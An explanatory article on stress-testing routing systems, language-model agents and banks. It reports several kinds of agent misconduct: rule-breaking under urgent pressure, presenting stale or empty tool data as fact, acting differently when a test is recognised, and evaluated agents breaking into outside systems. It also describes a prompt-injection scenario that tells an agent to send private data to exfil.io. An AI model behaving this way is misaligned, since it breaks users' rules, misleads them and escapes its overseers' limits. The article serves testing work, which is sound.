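According to *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026), researchers have observed the paradox in New York, Boston and Seoul. In Seoul, traffic sped up after the city removed an expressway. These cases suggest the paradox but don't prove it, because some people stop driving when a road closes, which would also reduce congestion. A tester might encounter the free link as a shortcut that a software update adds to every car's map. A test with one car would show a trip of about 40 minutes instead of 65.

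### A policy that stops working as it spreads

An even simpler network has two roads. Road A always takes 60 minutes. Road B takes 60 minutes times the share of all traffic on it. Suppose everyone used A because B was missing from their maps, and a new navigation program now sends all its users to B.

| Adoption share | Users' trip (minutes) | Everyone else's trip (minutes) | Average trip (minutes) |
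|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 | 60 | 59.4 |
| 25% | 15 | 60 | 48.8 |
| 50% | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| 75% | 45 | 60 | 48.8 |
| 100% | 60 | – | 60 |

In a pilot with 1% of drivers, the program would cut an hour's drive to less than a minute. If everyone used it, nobody would save any time, and the equilibrium would take an average of 60 minutes per driver against a best possible 45, a ratio of exactly 4/3. Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga (2012), in *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms*, point out that two parallel roads are enough to reach this maximum.

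Users cannot detect the turning point at 50% from their own travel times. At 75% adoption, a driver who moves from A to B still saves 15 minutes but adds a combined 45 minutes to the trips of those already on B.

### Why past records cannot show the effect

Road B's recorded travel times come from days when few people drove on it. A million more records from such days would only give a more precise estimate of how fast B is when it is nearly empty. The records show travel times under earlier policies, and the new policy will change those times.

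Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this problem a formal statement. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict, and they name traffic forecasts as an example. Let θ be the system's decision rule and D(θ) the distribution of data that arises when θ is in use. The performative risk is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ),

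where ℓ is the loss on one case Z. A held-out score uses the same loss but draws Z from D(θ_old), the data that an earlier rule produced.

The two-road example shows how much these quantities can differ. Suppose everyone uses the program, and θ is the share of drivers it sends to B. Under the old rule θ was 10%, so the records show B taking 6 minutes. Held-out evaluation of a new rule that sends everyone to B therefore gives an average trip of 6 minutes, but the average when the rule is in use is 60 minutes.

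Developers often respond to changed data by retraining, but this may not fix the problem. After everyone has moved to B, the new records show 60 minutes on both roads, so retraining leaves the rule unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues call such a rule performatively stable, because it is the best response to the data it creates. A stable rule is not necessarily the best one, and here sending half the drivers to each road would save 15 minutes per trip.

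Retraining may also never settle. If both roads were like B, a program that sent everyone down one of them would record 60 minutes there and almost none on the other. It would then send everyone to the other road, and would keep switching after each update. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond only weakly to changes in the rule. Retraining may not converge if any of these conditions fails.

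Their framework assumes that the same rule always produces the same data, so it leaves out drivers who are still learning. It also doesn't supply D(θ), which testers have to estimate by simulating the new rule or releasing it in stages. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's (2023) review of later work, *Performative Prediction*, distinguishes learning existing patterns, which is all a held-out score measures, from steering them.

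### Evidence from routing simulations

In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome with routes from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and three TomTom settings. For each service, they raised the share of cars following its advice from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points, and repeated each step ten times with different cars. The remaining cars took a slightly randomised version of the fastest route.

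At full adoption of a navigation service in heavy traffic, the number of road segments carrying any cars fell by 12–14% in Florence, 4–7% in Milan and 10–14% in Rome. The effect on emissions varied more. In Rome, Bing Maps reduced average CO₂ emissions most at an adoption share of 20%, but at high shares emissions rose up to 9.1% above the level without any navigation service. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services still cut emissions by 19–22% at full adoption. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that the services in Rome directed cars onto already busy major roads, while those in Milan used roads with spare capacity.

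The simulation used routes based on typical traffic rather than live conditions. A live service would detect some of the jams its own users cause and send later drivers elsewhere, so the simulation may overstate the concentration of traffic. Live advice can also shift many drivers at once, which the simulation could not show.

Automated cars that learn their own routes add another difficulty, because they can gain at other drivers' expense. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, simulated traffic in the German city of Ingolstadt and turned 40% of the drivers into automated cars that learned to minimise their own travel time. Other vehicles' trips became 1.7% longer. The researchers then gave each car the reward

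r = −(own travel time) − β × (marginal cost).

The marginal cost is the time that one car adds to everyone else's trips, measured by rerunning the same day without that car. When the reward included this cost, the increase in other vehicles' travel time fell to 1.1%, and the automated cars' own trips also became shorter. Giving the marginal cost too much weight slowed the whole system.

The size of these effects depends on the network and the learning method. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) replaced a third of the drivers with learning cars, which gained up to 5%. In the Manhattan experiment of *RouteRL* (2025), the automated cars' advantage over human drivers shrank as their share rose from 12.5% to 20%. In one case in *URB* (2025), a benchmark for city routing, trips became longer for both the automated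 cars and the human drivers. Most of these changes are far smaller than those in the two-road example, so testers should not assume that every fleet will cause a severe jam.

### Several automated vehicles in one test

Vehicles also react to each other over seconds, when they merge, overtake or give way. Most simulated tests place one automated car among scripted cars, which follow a fixed plan or very simple rules. In *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026) describe an automated car that avoids a scripted one. When they replaced the scripted car with a second automated car that had the same start and destination, the two collided. Each car adjusted its path in response to the other, which a scripted car cannot do.

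The tool EVITA searches for scenes in which automated cars influence each other in many ways. It records an interaction if a car changes its planned path and a nearby car, traffic light or road sign probably caused the change. It then classifies the change by direction and size. The search favours scenes with many interactions of different kinds but few cars, since a collision between three cars is easier to diagnose than one among 20.

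Cavaleri and colleagues used EVITA to test FrenetiX, a research planner, on simulated highways and Baidu's Apollo in simulated cities. They report that EVITA produced more varied interactions than DoppelTest, an earlier tool for scenes with several automated cars. Variety measures danger only indirectly, so collisions and traffic violations remain the more important results. They also tested FrenetiX and Apollo separately, but a city with several robotaxi companies would need tests that put different companies' software on the same road.

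#### Robotaxis that blocked each other

During the San Francisco blackout, some Waymo cars blocked other Waymo cars. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith observed that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars before others, and that this may be difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car as independent.

This was a coordination failure, because the robotaxis had no joint plan. It differs from strategic congestion, in which each driver who crowds onto road B gains something by going there, at least at first. A robotaxi gains nothing by blocking another car from the same fleet, and the company wants both to move.

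Suppose three robotaxis are stopped one behind another in a narrow street, and the car at the back asked for help first. An assistant who answers requests in order of arrival clears that car to proceed, but it can't move. If the front car is tenth in the queue, all three wait while the assistant answers nine other requests. A dispatcher who can see the whole street would answer the front car first.

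The two problems also need different remedies. A toll or a changed reward can reduce strategic congestion because it changes what each driver gains from a route, but it would not free the three robotaxis. To test for coordination failures, operators can place a few simulated cars where they block each other and measure how long the street takes to clear. They can run the test first with each car handled separately, then with a dispatcher who sets the order in which they move.

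### Language-model agents that share a road

Software agents built on the same language model may respond similarly to the same message, much as similar models make the same mistakes. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested this in a game with two identical roads. If n of N players choose a road, the trip takes 20 + 80n/N minutes, so everyone's trip takes 60 minutes when the players split evenly.

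In the main experiment, 50 agents, all using the same small GPT model, chose a road in each of 60 rounds. Every agent saw its own last five trips. Ezaki and colleagues varied the daily message sent to all the agents and ran each version ten times.

| Daily message | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 64 |
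| The same tip, with a warning that many others may follow it | 95 |

Without a message, almost all the agents switched roads together every round. With the warning, about 96% stayed on one road and left the other nearly empty. At a split of 47 to 3, a trip on the crowded road took 95 minutes, while an agent that switched alone would have needed 26 minutes. This was not a user equilibrium, since nearly every agent could have shortened its trip by switching alone. A tester who only calculated the equilibrium would have predicted an even split instead of this congestion.

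In groups of 20 agents, trips averaged 71 minutes when all of them saw yesterday's times, 65 when five got the tip and warning instead, and 95 when all 20 did. Tests at only 0% and 100% would not have shown that giving the tip and warning to a quarter of the agents shortened the average trip.

#### Groups of agents and people

Ezaki and colleagues then recruited people online and paid them more for shorter trips. Groups of 20 people who received the tip and warning averaged about 62 minutes. Some people usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, so their choices largely balanced out. Another 240 people played in 24 mixed groups. They knew that some players were AI agents but not how many.

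| Agents in a group of 20 | People's trips (minutes) | Agents' trips (minutes) | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |
| 20 | – | about 96 | about 96 |

With 10 agents, the group's average travel time was almost as good as with an even split, but the agents' trips were over nine minutes longer than the people's. People had learned to take the road that the agents avoided. In the Ingolstadt simulation, it was the other drivers who lost time because of the automated cars. Since either group can end up worse off, a test has to report results for each separately.

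#### How general the result is

The jam depended strongly on the model and its settings. Adding the warning lengthened trips by only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When the original GPT model reasoned before answering, trips under the warning took 70 to 75 minutes instead of about 92. Yet agents running GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, crowded onto one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning. A new model version can therefore change how a population behaves, so the results of an earlier population test may no longer apply.

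The game is much simpler than a city, and every prompt asked the agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to avoid the tip. The results for mixed groups are also less certain than those for agent-only groups, because the number of agents was linked to the order in which people joined the study.

The way a prompt presents past rounds also affects how agents behave. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had language-model agents repeatedly play a routing game based on Braess's network and tested eight ways of describing the history. The agents came closer to equilibrium and switched less when they received a summary instead of the full transcript, and when they saw how much better their best option would have been instead of just their payoff. Telling them less about other players' choices also helped.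 Ezaki and colleagues suggest that in markets where software sets prices, the collective outcome can similarly depend on how the programs learn and on their prompts.

### Building an adoption-share test

These results suggest a test with five parts.

- **Vary the adoption share from near zero to one.** Testers can start with 1%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and add steps where the total cost starts to rise. At each share, they should repeat the run with a different random choice of users.
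- **Mix the population.** Some runs should contain only copies of the system, and others should add rival systems and people. A fleet that copes with its own copies may still fail when a competitor's cars react differently.
- **Let the others adapt.** One run can hold everyone else's choices fixed, as the Ingolstadt simulation did. A second should give them many simulated days to change routes, because the people in the mixed groups became better at avoiding the agents during the game. If the developers plan to retrain the system on new data, the test should include that as well.
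- **Add a shock.** In the two-road example, suppose that B loses a lane and now takes 120 minutes times its share of traffic. At an adoption share of 10%, users still need only 12 minutes. At 75% they need 90, while road A takes 60. Closing a road completely shows whether the whole fleet diverts to the same alternative.
- **Report costs for everyone.** The results should give the average cost for users, for everyone else and for the whole population, along with the best achievable average where testers can calculate it. They should also say how much one user could gain by switching alone. A large gain, like the 69 minutes in the GPT experiment, means that the system is making poor choices even for its own users.

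Testing every combination of six adoption shares, three populations, fixed or adaptive behaviour and two road conditions ten times takes 720 runs. Testers can save time by varying only the adoption share at first, then adding the other conditions near the shares the company expects to reach. Measuring each vehicle's marginal cost takes far more computation. Psarou and colleagues calculate that 400 cars over 10,000 training days would need four million extra simulations, although they got similar results by measuring only the cars with the most influence on traffic.

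### Doubts about the simulated drivers

The results of any such test depend on how the simulated people and rival systems behave. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, write that no accurate models of human route choice exist, so developers cannot rely entirely on simulated training. Simulated tests have the same limitation. A company could also, perhaps unintentionally, choose simulated behaviour that makes its own system look best.

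Testers can repeat the test with several behaviour models and check which conclusions still hold. The table shows this for the two-road example, with an adoption share of 25%.

| What the other drivers do | Traffic on road B | Users' trip (minutes) | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stay on road A | 25% | 15 | 48.8 |
| Half of them move to B | 62.5% | 37.5 | 45.9 |
| All move to B | 100% | 60 | 60 |

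Users save 45 minutes only if nobody else reacts. We can be more confident that the program does not make the average trip longer than the original 60 minutes, because this holds in all three cases.

Agreement between behaviour models is weaker evidence if they all leave out the same response. For example, none of the three models above includes drivers who cut in front of robotaxis because they expect the robotaxis to brake. A staged release can check the models against real behaviour, but a release to 1% of drivers across a large city tests them only at low adoption. Releasing the system to most of the drivers in one small town would show how people respond when adoption is high.

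## Software agents with unreliable tools and heavy loads

The language-model agents in the route-choice game only had to pick a road. Most agents work through tools, programs that look up records, send messages or place orders. The model writes a request, the tool returns a reply, and the model uses the reply to choose its next step.

An agent knows about the world mainly through its tools' replies, so a tool that returns an error or last week's data is much like a failing camera. During a demand surge, the agent waits in a queue or faces a rate limit, a cap on how many requests a customer may send per minute. An outage at the company that runs the model is a possible common cause of failure, because it stops every agent that uses the model.

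Long tasks encounter more faults than short ones. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) injects faults at each tool step with a fixed probability λ, set between 0 and 0.5. A task with n steps has at least one fault with probability 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. If λ is 10%, the probability is 41% for five steps and 65% for ten, so a fault rate means little unless the task length is also given.

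### Visible and silent faults

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tested nine models on 400 tasks that each chain several simulated tools. They ran every task without faults and then with four kinds of fault. The tool returned either a visible error, such as "not found", or a correctly formatted reply with wrong content, and it did so on either a single call or every later call to that tool. The table shows the share of tasks that three of the models completed.

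| Model | No fault | Visible error, one call | Visible error, permanent | Wrong content, one call | Wrong content, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 49% | 27% | 6% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 71% | 60% | 30% | 7% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42% | 42% | 19% | 3% | 2% |

When a fault lasts for one call, an agent can recover by calling the tool again, whether the fault is visible or silent. The agents did much worse with silent faults because they usually accepted the reply and carried on. A prompt that warned of tool failures and suggested remedies raised Claude's success to 76% after a single visible error, almost its score without faults, but to only 28% after a single wrong reply.

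In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) gave five agents 120 scenarios with a faulty tool reply to test whether they report the fault. In most scenarios, an agent passed if it acknowledged the problem instead of inventing a result or repeating a wrong one. The agents passed 92% of the scenarios with timeouts, refusals and similar errors, but only 48% of those with stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data.

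In one scenario, the user wanted the latest population of India and the tool returned the figure from the 2011 census. The reply included the year, yet three of the five agents presented the figure as current. Empty replies caused similar mistakes. If a search for unpaid invoices fails and returns nothing, an agent may report that the customer owes nothing. The best agent handled nine of the ten empty replies correctly, while two others handled only one.

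Automatic retries raised the weakest agent's result on timeouts from 3 out of 10 to 10 out of 10. They did not help with stale data, because the tool returned the same outdated figure. Mazumder and Lia wrote the data-quality scenarios themselves and injected one fault at a time, so their percentages do not estimate how often agents fail in use.

### Which faults to inject

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) chose a more realistic mix of faults for *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* by analysing 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source projects. These projects connect tools to models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. In this mix, 71% of faults are explicit errors, 19% are wrong or malformed content, and 10% are delays or missing replies. About 91% persist until someone repairs them.

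A program placed between the agents and their tools then injected these faults. Another language model scored the results, and the average score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The share of runs that finished fell only from 98% to 93%, so a monitor that counted finished runs would have missed most of the damage.

Agents gave plausible answers without evidence from their tools in 27 of 450 runs with faults and 21 of 450 runs without, so the faults caused few of these answers. A tester who looked only at the runs with faults would have blamed the faults for them. One agent, for example, did a set of unit conversions from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task but 1.2 for its use of tools.

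Part of the fall was unavoidable, since no agent can get live data from a tool that has stopped working. Public bug reports overrepresent lasting faults, because people are more likely to report a fault they can reproduce. Iannillo and colleagues therefore call their mix of faults a stress profile and do not treat it as a forecast.

The experiment used two models from one family, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The larger model kept no more of its normal score under faults, although the uncertainty was wide. Zhu and colleagues found a related pattern in six models with public weights from several developers. A tenfold increase in size was associated with a success rate 18 percentage points higher without faults, but a rate of recovery from faults only 5 points higher. Six models are a small sample, but neither experiment supports using a high score without faults as a substitute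 for testing with them.

### Retrying without repeating the action

A retry is harmless when the agent is only reading data. But if the agent orders a pump and the connection fails before the confirmation arrives, ordering again may buy two pumps, and assuming the first order went through may leave the customer with none.

Engineers can avoid duplicates by making the action idempotent. The agent's software gives each order an identifier, and the supplier's system uses it to carry out each order only once, however often it arrives. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested this and other safeguards by crashing the software around an agent and replaying its requests. In 200 such cases, three simpler set-ups each repeated the action 117 times, while the full set of safeguards never repeated it.

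Xu also removed the step that checks with the receiving system, after a crash, whether the action took place. There were still no duplicates, so a test that counts only duplicates would have passed this set-up. But in all 100 cases where the crash followed the action, the software could not determine whether the action had happened.

With the full safeguards, the software could process only about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest set-up. Safeguards that make a system more reliable under faults can therefore reduce its capacity for surges, so testers need to measure both reliability and capacity.

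Xu's preprint has not been peer reviewed. Xu replayed 96 recorded model responses, so the experiment tests the surrounding software and not whether a model would choose to retry. To count actions, Xu used the receiving system's record because the agent's own log may be wrong after a crash, and this method is useful for any agent test.

### Rate limits and a shared provider

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks with injected rate-limit refusals, timeouts and partial replies. Gupta reports that rate limits did the most harm, with success 2.5 percentage points lower than under a mixture of faults. But each fault type had only 80 runs, so the difference amounts to two runs.

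A simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults and made 1.2 extra tool calls per fault. An agent that also wrote reflections on its failures recovered from 35 of 52 and made 1.8 extra calls.

In Gupta's test, the tester sets the probability that a request is refused. Under a real rate limit, refusals depend on how many requests arrive, which can turn a modest fault into an overload. Suppose a company is allowed 600 tool calls a minute and each task needs 10. Its agents can then finish 60 tasks a minute, and normally 50 arrive.

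Now suppose a fifth of the calls fail. With 1.2 extra calls per failure, a task needs about 12.4 calls and capacity falls to 48 tasks a minute, so the queue grows even under ordinary demand. A single agent tested with the same faults would only finish its tasks a little late.

All of these experiments interfere with tools and leave the model running. To test the failure of a shared model provider, operators can block every agent's access to the model at once, while many have half-finished actions, and then restore it. A backup model from another company may keep the service going, but it can respond differently to the same prompts and may share some of the first model's errors. It needs its own fault tests before an outage forces operators to use it.

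### Rules under pressure

An agent can respond to an obstacle by breaking a rule. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) made two harder variants of TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent plans trips subject to rules such as a budget. Both variants keep the benchmark's basic constraints.

- The long-horizon variant ran for more than fifty steps, compared with 10 to 20 in standard benchmarks, with no feedback or human help.
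- The noisy-tools variant added temporary errors, partial replies and small formatting faults.

Both variants lowered the share of rules that the agents' plans satisfied. The share fell more for explicit requirements, such as the budget, than for common-sense ones, such as a reasonable route. A plan could therefore still look sensible to someone who did not check it against the user's instructions.

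The main experiment used 1,000 scenarios involving travel, websites, software tools and medical advice. In the high-pressure versions, the rules blocked the easiest way to meet an urgent request. In one case, the agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 AM without flying. It booked a flight as an exception after finding that the fastest train would arrive five hours late, but refused to book one when the request did not include the urgent wording.

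| Model | Rule checks passed, low pressure | Rule checks passed, high pressure | Goals reached, low pressure | Goals reached, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |

GPT-4o failed 28.9% of the rule checks under low pressure and 45.5% under high pressure. It also reached more goals under high pressure, so a test that measured only completed goals would have shown an improvement.

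Jiang and Tang conclude that agents trade safety for success and that stronger reasoning makes this worse. The evidence for both claims is mixed. Only two of the five models reached more goals under pressure. The "goals reached" figure also counts justified refusals of impossible tasks as successes, alongside goals reached by breaking rules. Compliance fell most in the two strongest models, but they still followed more rules under pressure than the other three. All five models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

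They also tried a remedy they call pressure isolation, in which one model call turns error messages and urgent requests into a neutral summary and a separate call plans from that summary alone. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the drop in compliance under pressure shrank from 22.4 to 12.5 percentage points. For Qwen3-32B, it shrank from 13.0 to 4.7 points, partly because compliance was already lower without pressure. Repeating the rules in that model's instructions left a larger drop but higher compliance under pressure, 40.9% against 35.4%. Testers should therefore choose between remedies by compliance under stress, not by the size of the drop.

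### Agents that run a supply chain

The Beer Game is a teaching exercise from the 1960s in which a retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory each decide every week how much to order from the next firm up the chain. Only the retailer sees customer demand, and deliveries usually take two weeks. Unsold stock and late orders cost money, and the four players try to keep the total cost low without talking to each other.

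In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents all four roles in a supply chain and compared their costs with those of more than 100 students in 12 Georgia Tech cohorts. Older models incurred roughly twice the student teams' costs. Without special preparation, GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% lower than the students' and Qwen-3 4B's were 77% lower. The best set-up, with extra information and a spending limit, saved up to 80%.

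The averages conceal large differences between runs of the same 25-week game.

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after training on the game | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

If GPT-5 mini's average cost was 33% below the students', the students averaged about 5,900, and the model's worst run cost almost 50% more than that.

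#### How orders grow up the chain

Suppose a wholesaler is short of 10 cases and orders 10 extra. Delivery takes two weeks, so it is still short the next week. If it ignores the cases already on the way, it orders another 10 and ends up with twice the extra cases it needed. The distributor sees a jump in demand and may overreact in the same way. When swings in orders grow from one firm to the next like this, it is called the bullwhip effect, and both people and software agents cause it.

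Long and colleagues identified a second kind of amplification, which they call agent bullwhip. They repeated the game with identical demand and measured how much each firm's order for a given week varied between runs. For firm k in week t, the amplification is

Ψ = (variance of firm k's order across runs) / (variance of the order from the firm below it).

A value above 1 means that the agents' own inconsistency increases further up the supply chain. With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders in week 15 barely differed between runs, while the distributor's and the factory's varied widely. The spread at each firm also grew over time. Orders still varied between runs when customers bought exactly four cases every week, so changes in demand could not have caused the variation.

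Taking the most common answer from 10 or even 100 samples for each decision did not help. According to Long and colleagues, the agents' ordering has a consistent flaw, such as ignoring goods already on the way, so a vote among copies of the same model repeats it. Training on simulated games worked much better, as the last row of the table shows.

#### Budget caps

A hard limit works even if the agent's judgement does not improve. Long and colleagues gave each agent a fixed budget and blocked any order that exceeded its remaining funds. Total costs fell by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3% for Qwen-3 4B, which placed fewer extreme orders even without the budget.

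The standard demand pattern is a weak test of a cap on order size, because customer orders rise only once, from four cases a week to eight, and a very large order is nearly always a mistake. In a real surge, such an order might be necessary, and the cap would then cause the shortage it was meant to prevent. Testers should run the game with and without the cap under several sizes of surge, and record how often the cap blocks an order that later demand would have justified.

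### Tests that a model may recognise

A language model may behave differently in a test than in real use, because the text it receives may contain signs that the situation is artificial. In one AgentCheck scenario, a hidden instruction tells the agent to forward private data to a site called exfil.io, a name that gives away the attack. The fault injector built by Iannillo and colleagues labels its altered replies so that logging software can identify them, and a tester has to make sure the model never receives that label.

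If a model behaves more carefully when it recognises a test, the results will look too good. Jiang and Tang suggest that their results understate the real risk because nothing was at stake, but the results could also overstate it, since a model that takes a scenario for fiction might break rules more readily than it would in real use.

Testers can check whether an agent recognises a test by changing suspicious details, such as invented names or identical error messages, and seeing whether its behaviour changes. They can also give a separate model an equal mix of test records and records of ordinary work, and ask it to tell them apart. If it is right much more than half the time, the agent under test may also be able to tell them apart.

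### Keeping a test away from real systems

An agent with live tools can send real messages and spend real money during a test. In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed that agents under evaluation had broken into other organisations' computer systems.

Stress tests aim to provoke unusual behaviour, which is risky if the agent can reach live tools. AgentCheck records the replies of real tools and replays them when it repeats a task with a fault added. Any call missing from the recording goes to the live tool. The agent therefore starts making live calls when it departs from its normal course, for example by placing a second order after a timeout.

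Safer tests use copies of the tools with invented accounts, and login details that cannot spend money or delete real data. Testers should block outside connections in a way the agent cannot change, and try to get past the block themselves before testing starts. They need to reset the copies after each run, because an order left over from one test may affect the next.

These precautions can make a test easier for the agent to recognise, since a copy of a booking system may hold only a dozen customers and never slow down. Filling the copy with altered records from real use, including their errors and delays, makes it more convincing while keeping the agent isolated from the outside world.

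## Deciding how severe a stress test should be

The designer of a stress test has to choose how many requests a surge brings, how thick the fog is or how many tools fail at once. Fragile systems pass if the stress is too mild, while a test so extreme that every system fails doesn't help anyone choose between designs.

### Four ways to choose a stress

Testers can replay a past crisis, write a hypothetical scenario, calculate the worst case within a defined range of conditions, or use reverse stress testing, which starts from a failure and works out what would cause it. The table shows how each method applies to the invented support desk described earlier, where 20 assistants answer up to 40 requests a minute from 800 robotaxis.

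| Method | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replay a past crisis | Repeat the San Francisco blackout of December 2025 | The next crisis may be different |
| Write a scenario | Combine a blackout with a concert and heavy rain | It contains only what its writers thought of |
| Calculate the worst case | Let a program vary demand and staffing within limits until waits are longest | The answer depends on the limits |
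| Work backwards | Ask what would leave 200 cars standing still | Many combinations could, and the method gives no probability for any of them |

A replay of a real crisis is hard to dismiss as impossible, but the records reflect the system as it was then. Waymo's cars now send fewer confirmation requests at dark traffic signals, so replaying the requests from 2025 would test the desk that answers them against outdated software. It is better to replay the cause, with the same signals going dark at the same times, and let the current software generate the requests.

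### How the Federal Reserve writes a scenario

The US Federal Reserve tests large banks every year against a hypothetical recession. Its *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026) sets out the same recession for 32 banks, using 28 variables over 13 quarters. In this scenario, share prices fall by about 58% and house prices by 30%, while unemployment rises from 4.5% to 10%. Banks with large trading operations also face a sudden market shock and the default of their largest counterparty.

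The Fed uses guides to narrow the range for some of the 28 paths, such as those for unemployment and house prices. It then uses a small model of the US economy to calculate growth, incomes, inflation and part of the path of interest rates, so that they fit the rise in unemployment. Scenarios for a robotaxi fleet need the same consistency. If a scenario turns off a city's traffic lights, it should also include slower traffic and a heavier load on the mobile network.

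The banks lost more than $708 billion in the 2026 scenario, but their combined capital ratio fell by only 1.6 percentage points and stayed above the required minimum (Federal Reserve, 2026). American Banker's *Banks ace stress test but no capital changes at stake* calls this the smallest fall since a 2020 reform of the test.

The small fall does not prove that banks had become safer, because the 2025 test covered 22 banks instead of 32 and its scenario was harsher in at least one respect. The economy shrank by 7.8% in the 2025 scenario and 4.6% in the 2026 one, while unemployment peaked at 10% in both, according to a comparison by the Federal Reserve (2026). Measuring severity by peak unemployment alone would have missed this difference.

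A shared scenario makes banks' results comparable, but it covers only one kind of trouble. The 2026 scenario is a recession in which safe interest rates fall, so it is a weak test for a bank that would lose most if rates rose. Banks can also prepare for a scenario they have seen. The Fed took comments on its proposal until 1 December 2025, largely kept the proposed severity, and applied the scenario to balance sheets dated 31 December. A bank could in principle have adjusted its holdings in time, much as a developer could tune a car for a test route published in advance.

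On 30 September 2026 the Fed's board voted six to one to approve new rules for its bank stress test, Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The Fed will invite comments on its scenarios and on major model changes every year. It will also test banks with large trading operations against two market shocks and count the larger loss for each bank, which partly addresses the complaint that the test relies on a single scenario.

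From 2028 the Fed will average each bank's results over two years. It expects the changes together to cut yearly swings in capital requirements by about half, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste*, a Brazilian news report. Governor Michael Barr opposed the rules and said they would significantly weaken the test. Averaging makes requirements steadier, but a bank that has just become fragile will also benefit from the previous year's better result.

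### Working backwards from a failure

In 2026, the European Central Bank took the opposite approach and started from the loss. It asked each of 110 banks to devise a geopolitical crisis that would lower its core capital ratio by 3 percentage points, as described in the ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026). Banks often chose military conflicts and disruptions to supply chains and energy, according to ABBL, Luxembourg's banking association.

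The exercise fixed the loss, so no bank could pass by losing less. The ECB was more interested in how well each bank could analyse the effects of a crisis on its business. Because the banks chose their own crises, the 110 scenarios are hard to compare, and a bank could make its own failure seem unlikely by choosing a far-fetched one. The EU-wide test, held every two years, gives all banks the same scenario.

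For the robotaxi desk, the queue grows once cars need help more often than once per 20 driving minutes. A reverse test looks for ways to reach that point. Suppose a blackout makes each car meet a dark signal every 4 driving minutes:

- With all 20 assistants at work, the desk reaches its limit if one crossing in five leads to a request.
- With half the assistants absent, one in ten is enough.
- With half the cars withdrawn and every assistant present, the desk can cope until two in five crossings lead to a request.

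The operator can compare these figures with its records. If 15% of crossings led to requests in earlier, smaller outages, a fully staffed shift could cope with the blackout but a half-staffed one could not. The tester still has to judge whether a half-staffed shift is credible, but did not have to guess how severe the next blackout would be.

### The power-grid rule

Grid planners use a rule, called N-1, that requires no probabilities. A grid with N elements, such as lines, generators and transformers, must keep working after the loss of any one of them. In North America, this requirement comes from *TPL-001-5.1*, a planning standard from NERC, the body that oversees grid reliability.

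An N-1-1 test adds a second loss after operators have adjusted the system to the first. NERC's *Standard TPL-001-4*, the previous version of the standard, lets operators disconnect some customers after the second loss, but restricts this more tightly after a single loss. If the second loss comes before operators can adjust the system, NERC classes the two losses together as an extreme event.

The order of losses can matter because operators adjust differently after each one. A grid with 1,000 elements has 1,000 single losses to check but 999,000 ordered pairs of losses.

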